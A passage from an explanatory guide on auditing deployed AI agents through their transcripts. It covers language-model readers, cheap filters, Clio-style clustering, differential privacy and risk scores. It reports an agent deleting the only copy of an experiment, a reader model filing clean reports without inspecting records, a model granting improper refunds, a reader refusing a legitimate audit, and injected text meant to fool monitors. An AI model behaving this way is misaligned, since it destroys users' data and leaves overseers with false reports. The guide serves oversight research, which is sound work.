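A person should also see findings with low confidence, sessions that the reader labelled "cannot tell", and cases where two readers disagree. In addition, someone has to read a sample of the sessions that no reader flagged, since the deployer otherwise has no way to learn what the readers miss. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the machine's label from the people who check it. They also advise repeating the check whenever the model changes, because a new model may apply the same rubric differently. (A deployer can then use the results to correct its counts statistically, as a later section explains.)

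### What transcript-analysis tools can reveal

Analysts can use existing tools for this work. Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs, runs keyword searches on a database of transcripts and applies rubrics to them. It prompts the language model to cite messages and retries if the answer doesn't fit the required format. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, also lets researchers search and summarise large sets of transcripts and apply rubrics to them.

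Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to examine 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. They gave two language models the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the reference answer, withheld the score, and asked whether the run should have counted as correct. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the airline's policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of this rise was expected, because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and excluding those would raise the average even if they were sound. The claim that the original scores were too low therefore depends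 on the manual checks.

The researchers also looked at 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between two current ones would want to know about such a difference, which the scores alone wouldn't show.

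### How much a cheap first stage saves

Zhang and colleagues wanted to catch harmful actions before they run, without the cost of having a language model read every one. In their system, a fixed filter examines each pending action and the steps before it. If the filter selects the action, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the recent trace and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones.

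The researchers didn't write the filter's rules by hand. A language model revised the rules and the reader's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The system kept a revision only if it raised the score

*J* = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

where *C* is the number of tokens spent on reading each run and *C*₀ is the number spent before tuning. With this weighting, halving the original cost is worth as much as five percentage points of detection.

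They tested the result on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, of which 81 were unsafe and 68 safe:

| | Model reads every action | Filter before tuning | Filter after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Readings per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it also lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. The model flagged ten unsafe runs when it read every action but missed them when the filter was on. In five of these runs, the filter had skipped the relevant action, and in the other five, the model read the relevant actions but rated them too mildly.

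These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The researchers kept only runs on which the benchmark's two labelling methods agreed, which removes many of the ambiguous cases that a deployer would face. The false-alarm rate is also unstable. The tuned system flagged 4 of 68 safe runs in the final test, but 8 of 33 in an earlier validation set.

Fourteen of the 59 detections came from refusals, where Anthropic's safety filter declined to process the trace. The system treats every refusal as an alarm. If refusals didn't count, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% with the tuned filter and 64.2% with full reading. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible when the alternative is to let a possibly harmful action run. But the person who receives the alarm gets no explanation and no cited step, so the system saves machine time but adds some human work.

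The system did better in two simulated multi-agent settings, where it flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full reading would. This was an easier test, since the filter selected only one action across all the harmless runs. The researchers propose adding harmless runs that include legitimate sensitive operations.

### Well-formed reports without inspection

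In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) study failures that arise between agents in business workflows. In one of their simulations, several service agents each give a customer a credit within their own limit, but the combined credits exceed the company's cap. The researchers had an auditor model read 100 recorded runs from five such workflows. The failure that the workflow was designed to provoke had occurred in 44 of the runs. The auditor received the messages, tool calls and results together with the company's policies and permissions. It had to report in a fixed structure and support each finding with step numbers and verbatim quotes.

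Four models did this task. GPT-5.6 Sol also did it with a short prompt that asked for free text:

| Reader | Reports with valid structure | Runs flagged, of 44 with the target failure | Runs flagged, of the other 56 | Findings whose citations resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
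| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 97 | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | Not applicable | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

A citation resolves if the cited step exists and contains the quoted words. When GPT-5.6 Sol reported in free text, it still flagged nearly all the target failures, but a program could trace fewer than half of its findings to the record. The required structure therefore made the findings much easier to check, but it did not guarantee that they were right, since a genuine quote may not prove the claim.

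Some flags on the other 56 runs may be correct, because those runs could contain failures that the researchers hadn't planned. In one, an agent told a customer that his account was marked as priority, but the records showed no such change. Ma and colleagues confirmed four of these findings against the records, but they had picked the four themselves. GPT-5 mini judged all 37 findings on these runs to be supported, which is weak evidence because it is another language model. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown.

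Grok missed 26 of the 44 target failures, although almost all of its reports were well formed. Its tool calls show why. It issued commands to inspect the record, waited less than a second, and reported no failures before the output arrived.

The format check couldn't detect this. It verifies that a report has the right fields and that any cited steps exist, and a report with no findings has no citations to verify. A reader that opened nothing can therefore file the same clean report as one that studied every step. A deployer who looked only at the share of valid reports, which was 97%, would have missed the problem. Each model read each run only once, so the fault may lie in how Grok worked with this software rather than in Grok generally.

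To catch readers who skip the work, the deployer can log the reader as well as the agent. A program can then reject any finding of no problems if the log shows that the reader never received the record's contents. The deployer can also mix in sessions with known failures to see whether the reader finds them. Neither check can confirm that a reader who opened every step understood them all, and the known failures may be easier to spot than the unknown ones.

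### Locating the error

Whoever has to fix an agent often needs to know where a session started to go wrong, not just that it did. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs out of disk space while building a project. The agent makes room by deleting the largest directory it can find, which holds the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then builds, and the benchmark records a success.

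They define a mistake as a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake matters most because errors spread: a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Two people marked the first mistake in each run and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. (On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

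Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did far worse. No model found more than 26.8% of first mistakes on software-engineering runs or 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones. Newer models have since overtaken all six and may do better.

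Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the six much larger models, so size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Scout also worked on scientific tasks it was not trained on. A deployer with a few thousand labelled transcripts might therefore gain more from training a small model than from paying for a bigger general one, though nobody has shown this for ordinary business sessions.

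Results were worse in the 2025 TRAIL tests, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to name both the type of error and its location. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the other 2026 tests, on 143 of the TRAIL traces. GPT-4o chose a step within two of the marked error in 18% of traces, but never the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), all six methods tested, each using DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored lower on 1,140 long traces than on an older set of 184.

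The *EAIR* experiment, in which two models flagged all 44 target failures, measured something different. To flag a run, Ma and colleagues' readers had to notice that a company rule had been broken. They were given the rules and tools for searching the record, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about seven minutes and used about 300,000 input tokens on each run. Their reports also had to trace where the failure began, but the count of 44 includes every target failure the reader flagged, whether or not it named the right step.

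Critics object to having language models read transcripts because someone then has to evaluate the model, which brings back the problems it was supposed to solve. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent reader. The evidence supports their view when the question is narrow and the model has a written rule to apply. It gives much less support to asking a model to read a long transcript and explain where the agent went wrong.

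### Common failures and their remedies

Length is the most obvious difficulty. The coding traces in TRAIL averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models tested couldn't process them. A deployer can split a transcript into smaller parts, but then no reader sees both a promise in step 4 and the action that breaks it in step 900. Summarising first keeps the whole session in view, but *TraceSIR* (2026), which describes such a system, acknowledges that the analysis depends on the language model that writes the summary. An index may work better. Ma and colleagues gave their auditor a map of which agent had contacted which agent, tool or document, and when. With the map, the auditor used 21.9% fewer input tokens and still identified all 44 target failures. A reader with a map still has to decide which steps to open.

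Truncation removes evidence less noticeably. Zhang and colleagues keep everything that agents write but shorten ordinary tool output, such as web pages and command logs. This saves money, but hidden instructions that mislead an agent often arrive in such pages. The experiments in *Audit tools of the trade* added a notice to each shortened block explaining how the model could retrieve the full text. This is a good remedy if the full text still exists and the reader asks for it. If the logging software cut the text before storing it, the reader should answer "cannot tell".

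A reader who doesn't know what was authorized can flag proper actions and miss improper ones. A $400 refund looks improper to a reader who doesn't know that a manager approved it. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, four service roles each made a payment they were authorized to make, but together the payments gave the customer $54.99, which exceeded the $40 cap. Anyone who read one payment at a time, or who didn't know about the cap, would have found nothing wrong. The reader therefore needs the agent's full instructions, the policies in force at the time and the record of approvals. But written policies can be wrong or inconsistent, as the nine faulty airline tasks show, and verbal approvals leave no record.

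More context does not always help, however. *Audit tools of the trade* tested auditor models that invent scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another model, which is a different job from reading logs. When the auditors tried to provoke cheating on impossible coding tasks, giving them transcripts of the other model's past behaviour raised the cheating scores for all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But these auditors had also received the abstract of the paper that the transcripts came from, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts had no clear effect under a different description of cheating, and no consistent effect on the two other behaviours tested. Giving the auditors an example codebase lowered the cheating scores for two pairs, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, while the other two pairs already scored near the bottom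 of the scale.

The study had only about 20 runs per condition, and its results may not carry over to reading logs. Still, they are a reason to test each addition to a log-reading model's prompt separately. A short description of what to look for may help the model more than many past transcripts.

Text in the transcript can also influence the reader. Dubois and colleagues found that their reader sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity puzzle instead of grading the agent's attempt. They recommend clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends, and telling the reader that its only job is to grade it. Such instructions don't always work. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the reader refused to audit a trace in which the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Neutral audit instructions didn't prevent the refusal, but deleting the word "silently" from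 the trace did. An agent or an outsider can also write text intended to make a harmful action look harmless, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who know about the monitor to future work. Fixed rules aren't open to this kind of persuasion, which is a good reason to keep them for payments and deletions even when a language model reads everything.

Finally, a reader may make the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent misreads a refund policy, a reader that uses the same model will probably misread it too. Dubois and colleagues also note that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. The usual remedy is to use a reader from another company, or several readers, and to send their disagreements to a person. *Audit tools of the trade* averaged the scores of three judges from different developers, and the judges agreed only moderately. Disagreement shows where at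 least one reader is wrong, but it can't reveal an error that all of them make. Rahman and colleagues' six models came from five companies, and each missed most of the first mistakes.

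## Turning many sessions into an activity report

In June, 40 of the shop's 2,000 refund sessions lacked an identity check. A report could give this as 2% of refund sessions or as 0.4% of all 10,000 sessions that month. If one person with a list of stolen order numbers started 25 of the 40, and 15 different people started the rest, the report could also give the figure as 16 people. All three figures are correct, but they suggest different problems, so whoever writes the report has to decide in advance what to count.

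### Units and denominators

| Unit | A question it suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | How often does the payment tool fail? | Harm that takes several steps |
| Session | How often does the agent skip the identity check? | One customer doing the same thing in many sessions |
| User | Is anyone collecting many small refunds? | One person with many accounts |
| Agent | Is version 3.2 worse than version 3.1? | A fault in a single running copy |

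The denominator should include only cases in which the event could have happened. A refund check can't be missing from a session about a late parcel, because no refund is involved. If the shop divides by all sessions and parcel questions double in December, the rate of missing checks will fall even though the agent handles refunds as before.

When an agent retries a refund, the shop should count attempts from the agent's log and payments from the payment company's ledger. Suppose the payment tool times out twice and succeeds on the third attempt. Two of the three calls failed, but the session succeeded. The customer may also have received three refunds, because a timeout doesn't prove that no money moved.

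Subagents can inflate the session count. If an agent hands parts of a job to nine subagents, each with its own log, software that counts logs will report ten sessions, nine of them probably short. It is better to count the job as one session and report the number of subagents separately.

The reporting period matters because the agent, its instructions and its users all change. If a new version is introduced partway through a month, the monthly average mixes the two versions and doesn't accurately describe either. The report also needs a rule for sessions that run past midnight on the last day of the month, such as counting them in the month they started.

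### Sampling calls or sessions

Many reports rely on a sample because reading every session is impractical. Sampling tool calls at random gives more weight to long sessions. Suppose that 90 sessions contain 2 tool calls each and 10 sessions contain 200 each. The short sessions account for 180 calls and the long ones for 2,000, so about 92% of the sampled calls (2,000/2,180) would come from the long sessions, which are 10% of all sessions.

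Sampling calls instead of sessions can reverse a result. Suppose short sessions make up 90% of sessions but only 8% of calls, and a person approved every action in the short sessions and none in the long ones. Human approval would then appear in about 90% of sampled sessions but only 8% of sampled calls. Similarly, if sessions average about 22 calls and the only irreversible call in each is a final email, only 4.6% of calls are irreversible, but every session contains one.

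An analyst who has sampled calls can still estimate shares of sessions by weighting each call by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of calls in its session. A sample of 1,090 calls would include about 1,000 from long sessions of 200 calls each and 90 from short sessions of 2 calls each. The weighted totals are 1,000/200 = 5 and 90/2 = 45, so long sessions make up 5 of 50, the correct 10%. This method works only if the log records which session each call belongs to.

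Random sampling can miss the long sessions, which contain most of the actions that could go wrong. A random sample of 10 of these 100 sessions has about a one in three chance of including no long session. A deployer can avoid this by sampling long and short sessions separately and weighting the results.

### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is visible only across many sessions. An agent that clicks a button on a web page may be testing the page, or it may be one of thousands clicking on adverts to defraud the advertiser. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for such patterns after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

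First, a language model summarises each interaction (a prompt and its response). This compresses up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images into a few hundred. Each summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language used.

The second step puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a single prompt. The language model writes a usage summary that breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a harm tier, using written definitions with examples, and is instructed to flag clearly harmful activity that the definitions don't mention. This is how the system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives.

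The tier determines which summaries a person reads. If the reviewer agrees that a usage summary suggests a violation, she reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because the cited prompts might come from the only three suspicious interactions out of 300.

Anthropic's staff compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of interactions with the original text. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor faults as adequate. At that error rate, a usage summary built from 300 interactions would draw on about 12 seriously inaccurate interaction summaries.

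The second step is harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call the usage summaries highly reliable in practice but give no figure. They measured how well the harm tiers matched the reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers read the original prompts only when the usage summary already showed signs of harm. A summary that left out the harm could therefore pass as correct. So a person needs to check some of the unflagged cases too, as with other readers.

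### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to examine individual users. To look across all users, it built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Analysts can use Clio without knowing in advance what to look for.

1. For each conversation, Clio extracts "facets", which are attributes such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. Software counts the turns, and a language model answers questions such as what task the user wanted done.
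2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers (a vector), so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. "Refund for a broken lamp" and "money back on a cracked kettle" would be close together.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into *k* clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps to reduce the total squared distance between vectors and their centres.
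4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Clio groups the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something more specific.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that answers the questions and the model that describes the clusters are both instructed to leave out private information. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

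Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But real conversations are messier than synthetic ones, and the test covered topics, which are easier to identify than misconduct. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic also used Clio to find coordinated abuse. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff who investigated the accounts found a spam network and banned it. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

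Clusters can also help test other methods of reviewing sessions. Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged in each cluster with a separate rating of how concerning those conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A deployer could compare its fixed rules with its language-model reader in the same way.

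### What a cluster can't tell a reader

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that results depended on how the researchers worded their questions. Conversations can end up in the wrong category if a question is badly worded, and the error is hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic withheld one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

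Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how to read the results. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no "nothing" option, Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Cluster titles also tend to describe the worst conversations in the cluster, so ordinary legal guidance can end up under "uncredentialed legal advice".

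Cluster sizes are also uncertain, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for learning what each category contains. The shop would use the rubric to count misstatements, then cluster the flagged sessions to see what the agent gets wrong.

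### Reports with a formal privacy guarantee

Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 pilot and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that the audit assumed too weak an adversary and that several informal safeguards together don't amount to a guarantee.

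Differential privacy offers a guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect what a system releases. A system *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

for every pair of datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and every set *E* of possible outputs. When ε and δ are small, the published report looks much the same with or without a particular conversation, so a reader can learn little about that conversation.

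*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio with this guarantee. It adds random noise when it computes the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

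Stronger privacy makes Urania's summaries less complete. With the noise switched off, they covered 91% of the topics in a simplified, non-private version of Clio. They covered 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting is not very strict. Its ε values, including 1 for building the keyword list, add up to 5, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 148. At the weakest setting they add up to 17, and the factor is about 24 million.

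The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. A customer who contacts the shop 50 times gets much weaker protection, because all 50 sessions affect the report. Google has still used the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to conversations about generating and editing images.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that starts from the questions an analyst wants answered. It works out which attributes the questions require, sorts conversations into categories and subcategories, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On a public set of chatbot conversations, a language model that saw only this table answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly, depending on the privacy setting. It answered 45% to 46% correctly with the next best method and 6% to 7% with Urania. The comparison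 gives SHIP an advantage, because it was designed for such questions and Urania was designed for open-ended exploration.

SHIP couldn't recover long sequences of topics within a conversation because each exact sequence was too rare to detect through the noise. This is a serious limitation for agents, because their sessions are long sequences of actions and the order often determines whether harm occurred. Differential privacy is also designed to obscure rare events. That suits a published report, but the deployer's own investigators need a report that includes those events, such as a single session in which an agent deleted the backups.

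### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applies these methods to agents. It uses two datasets because neither is enough on its own. The first is traffic from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. This traffic covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably group the requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and contains whole sessions, but they are mostly about programming.

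From the API, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls at random. Claude examined each call together with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it appears to work independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group. These are some of the highest-scoring clusters:

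| Cluster | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending reminders before meetings | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

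These are percentages of calls, not sessions. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If sessions averaged 20 calls and none contained more than one irreversible call, 16% of sessions would contain one. Anthropic couldn't calculate the true share because it couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same session. For the same reason, it couldn't detect harm that builds up over several steps, and agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, count for more in the percentages.

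The figure for human involvement is probably too high, and Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when the "user" message was a text for the agent to moderate. The figure may also leave out some human involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

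Anthropic can't separate real actions from tests in the high-risk clusters. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. It also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by two companies wouldn't appear. The ratings are most useful for comparing clusters. A risk score of 4.4 has no meaning on its own, because Claude used its general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each number.

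The Claude Code data show how people supervise an agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that newcomers, and people returning from holiday projects to narrower work tasks, may explain the fall. If so, the 99.9th percentile could fall without anyone giving Claude less freedom on the same kind of task.

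Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Together, these figures suggest that as people gain experience, they switch from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. A report that gave only the first figure would make it look as if they stop paying attention.

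### A later study of whole sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) uses the session as its unit of analysis. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

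This study, unlike the API study, checked some of the model's labels against automatic records. Claude Code records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code had such changes on record. The shop could similarly compare sessions that a reader labels "refund paid" with the ledger. No automatic record exists for less concrete labels, such as the user's expertise.

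The study also shows how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. Among sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice, 77% succeeded at least partly, but only 15% met the strictest standard, which requires the model to classify the session as a success and to find firm evidence such as passing tests. For sessions with more expert users, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. A report should define success before the results are known, because someone who wanted to praise or criticise the agent could otherwise choose the standard that suited them.

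When Anthropic estimated how expertise affects the amount of work done per prompt, it accounted for some people having several sessions, because one person's sessions resemble each other. If 10 customers have 100 sessions each and the correlation between sessions of the same customer is 0.1, the 1,000 sessions give about as much information as 92 unrelated ones, since 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 92. A report that treated all 1,000 as unrelated would make its percentages look about three times as precise as they are.

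The study excluded sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. It also excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal from its analysis of success. Both choices make sense for a study of how people work with Claude, but an audit should include the unattended sessions because nobody was there to notice a mistake.

### What averages and minimum group sizes hide

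Suppose that a cluster contains 100 calls, of which 95 have a risk of 1 and five have a risk of 10. Its mean risk is 1.45. Another cluster, with 55 calls rated 1 and 45 rated 2, has the same mean but contains nothing to worry about. A report should therefore also give the highest rating and the number of calls above some threshold. (How to combine several ratings into one score is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

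Medians can also hide changes in the longest turns, when an agent can do the most before anyone looks. The median length of a Claude Code turn barely changed while the longest turns nearly doubled.

Minimum group sizes hide rare events. If the minimum is 50 sessions and the agent deleted backups in three, those three sessions disappear from the report or end up in a larger cluster with a name like "file maintenance". Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to release on their own, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

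The minimum doesn't always protect privacy either. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70 show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration. The report omits the number with high frustration, but anyone can work out that it is one.

A deployer may therefore need two reports. The first includes every finding and goes only to the people who investigate them. The second goes to a wider audience and leaves out small groups of sessions, but states how many sessions they contain in total so readers know how much is missing. Anthropic did something similar in its pilot when it told the outside researchers which clusters it had altered or removed. These made up 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study and covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations.

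### A model report

The invented report below covers the shop's support agent in September, the month of the $400 refund. It is the internal version.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | All sessions that started between 1 and 30 September 2026; subagents counted with their parent session |
| Volume | 12,400 sessions (August: 11,800) with 9,700 customers; 74,400 tool calls; the longest 1% of sessions made 14% of the calls |
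| Refunds | 2,300 sessions with at least one attempt; 2,460 attempts; 2,280 payments, totalling $118,560 |
| Changes | Agent version 3.2 and instructions version 12 since 8 September; reader's rubric unchanged |
| Permissions used | Refunds: 61 payments over $100, 60 of them with a person's approval. Deleting customer records: permitted, never used |
| Finding: no identity check | 23 of 2,300 refund sessions, or 1.0% (August: 2.0%). Until 7 September, 11 of 540; since then, 12 of 1,760 |
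| Finding: payment above the approved amount | 1 of 2,262 payments with a logged amount: $400 instead of $40, session s-7731 |
| Finding: customer misinformed about money or an action | The reader flagged 31 of 1,240 sampled sessions; a person confirmed 19 |
| Finding: another customer's data disclosed | 0 of the same 1,240 sessions |
| Unread share | Fixed rules checked every session. A language model read a random 10%. A person read 131 sessions: the 31 flagged and 100 others. Nobody and no model read the other 90% |
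| Known gaps | No tool arguments for 120 sessions on 19 September, including 18 payments, because of a logging fault; two ledger payments with no matching log entry; approvals by telephone not recorded |

The entry on identity checks shows why the report lists changes. The monthly rate of 1.0% doesn't show that the rate fell from 2.0% to 0.7% when the new version arrived. The fall is encouraging, but the new version may not have caused it, since the mix of customers may have changed in the same week.

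The 19 confirmed cases of misinformation come from a 10% sample, so the whole month probably contained about 190. This estimate doesn't include cases that the reader missed. A person read 100 unflagged sessions to check whether it had missed many.

The count of zero disclosures needs the most careful interpretation. If an analyst finds no cases in a random sample of *n* sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/1,240, or 0.24%, which would mean about 30 sessions in the month. This limit also assumes that the reader would have recognised another customer's data in any sampled session that contained it. The report can therefore fairly say "no disclosures found in a 10% sample", but not "no disclosures in September".

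The shop should probably look first at the two unmatched ledger payments, even though they are a small entry at the bottom of the table, because money left the agent's account without a record in the agent's log.

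## Building a risk score

The shop's September report has few enough findings that a person can decide which to investigate first. A deployer with thousands of findings a month can use a risk score to rank them. The ranking depends on what the score measures and how it combines its inputs, so two reasonable formulas can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Four different quantities

People use "risk score" to mean at least four quantities. The table shows them for the session in which the agent refunded $400 instead of $40.

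| Quantity | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm of an action | How much could this call cost if it is wrong? | Up to $400, known before the payment runs |
| Probability that a session went wrong | How likely is it that the agent made a mistake or broke a rule? | Nearly 100%, once a reader has compared the approval with the payment |
| Severity of what happened | How much harm did the session cause? | $360 overpaid |
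| Standing exposure of the agent | How much harm could the agent do with its current permissions? | Refunds of any size, because the payment account has no cap, and deletion of customer records |

One number can't represent all four because each can change without the others. If the shop caps the payment tool at $100, the agent's exposure falls, but the $360 is still gone. A $4,000 refund that a manager correctly approved has high potential harm, a low probability of error and no severity. The permission to delete customer records, which the agent has never used, adds only to its exposure. If the shop combined all four into one score and it fell in October, nobody could tell whether fewer sessions had gone wrong or the agent had lost a permission.

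*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) separates some of these quantities in its instructions for a language model that reads traces. The model rates severity from 0 to 5 and confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence must reflect how directly the trace supports the finding, regardless of how severe the harm would be. The model also marks each harmful action as planned, attempted or succeeded, which distinguishes a failed attempt to delete a database from a successful one. A severity of 0 means that the run crashed before the agent started, while a harmless run gets a 1, so averaging the ratings would treat crashed runs as safer than harmless ones.

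### Choosing the inputs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists inputs for a risk score that software computes before a tool call runs: the type of action (such as reading, deleting or transferring), the resource it affects, signs that untrusted text has influenced the agent, the chain of delegated permissions, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour.

After a session, the deployer also knows what happened. Here is the $400 refund with six common inputs, each on an invented scale from 0 to 3:

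| Input | What the log shows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | $360 lost | 1 |
| Reversibility | The money has left the account, and recovery depends on the customer | 2 |
| Authorisation | Ten times the approved amount and four times the agent's limit | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | One customer's order and stored card, neither disclosed | 1 |
| Reach | One person outside the shop | 1 |
| Human approval | Required above $100, never requested | 3 |

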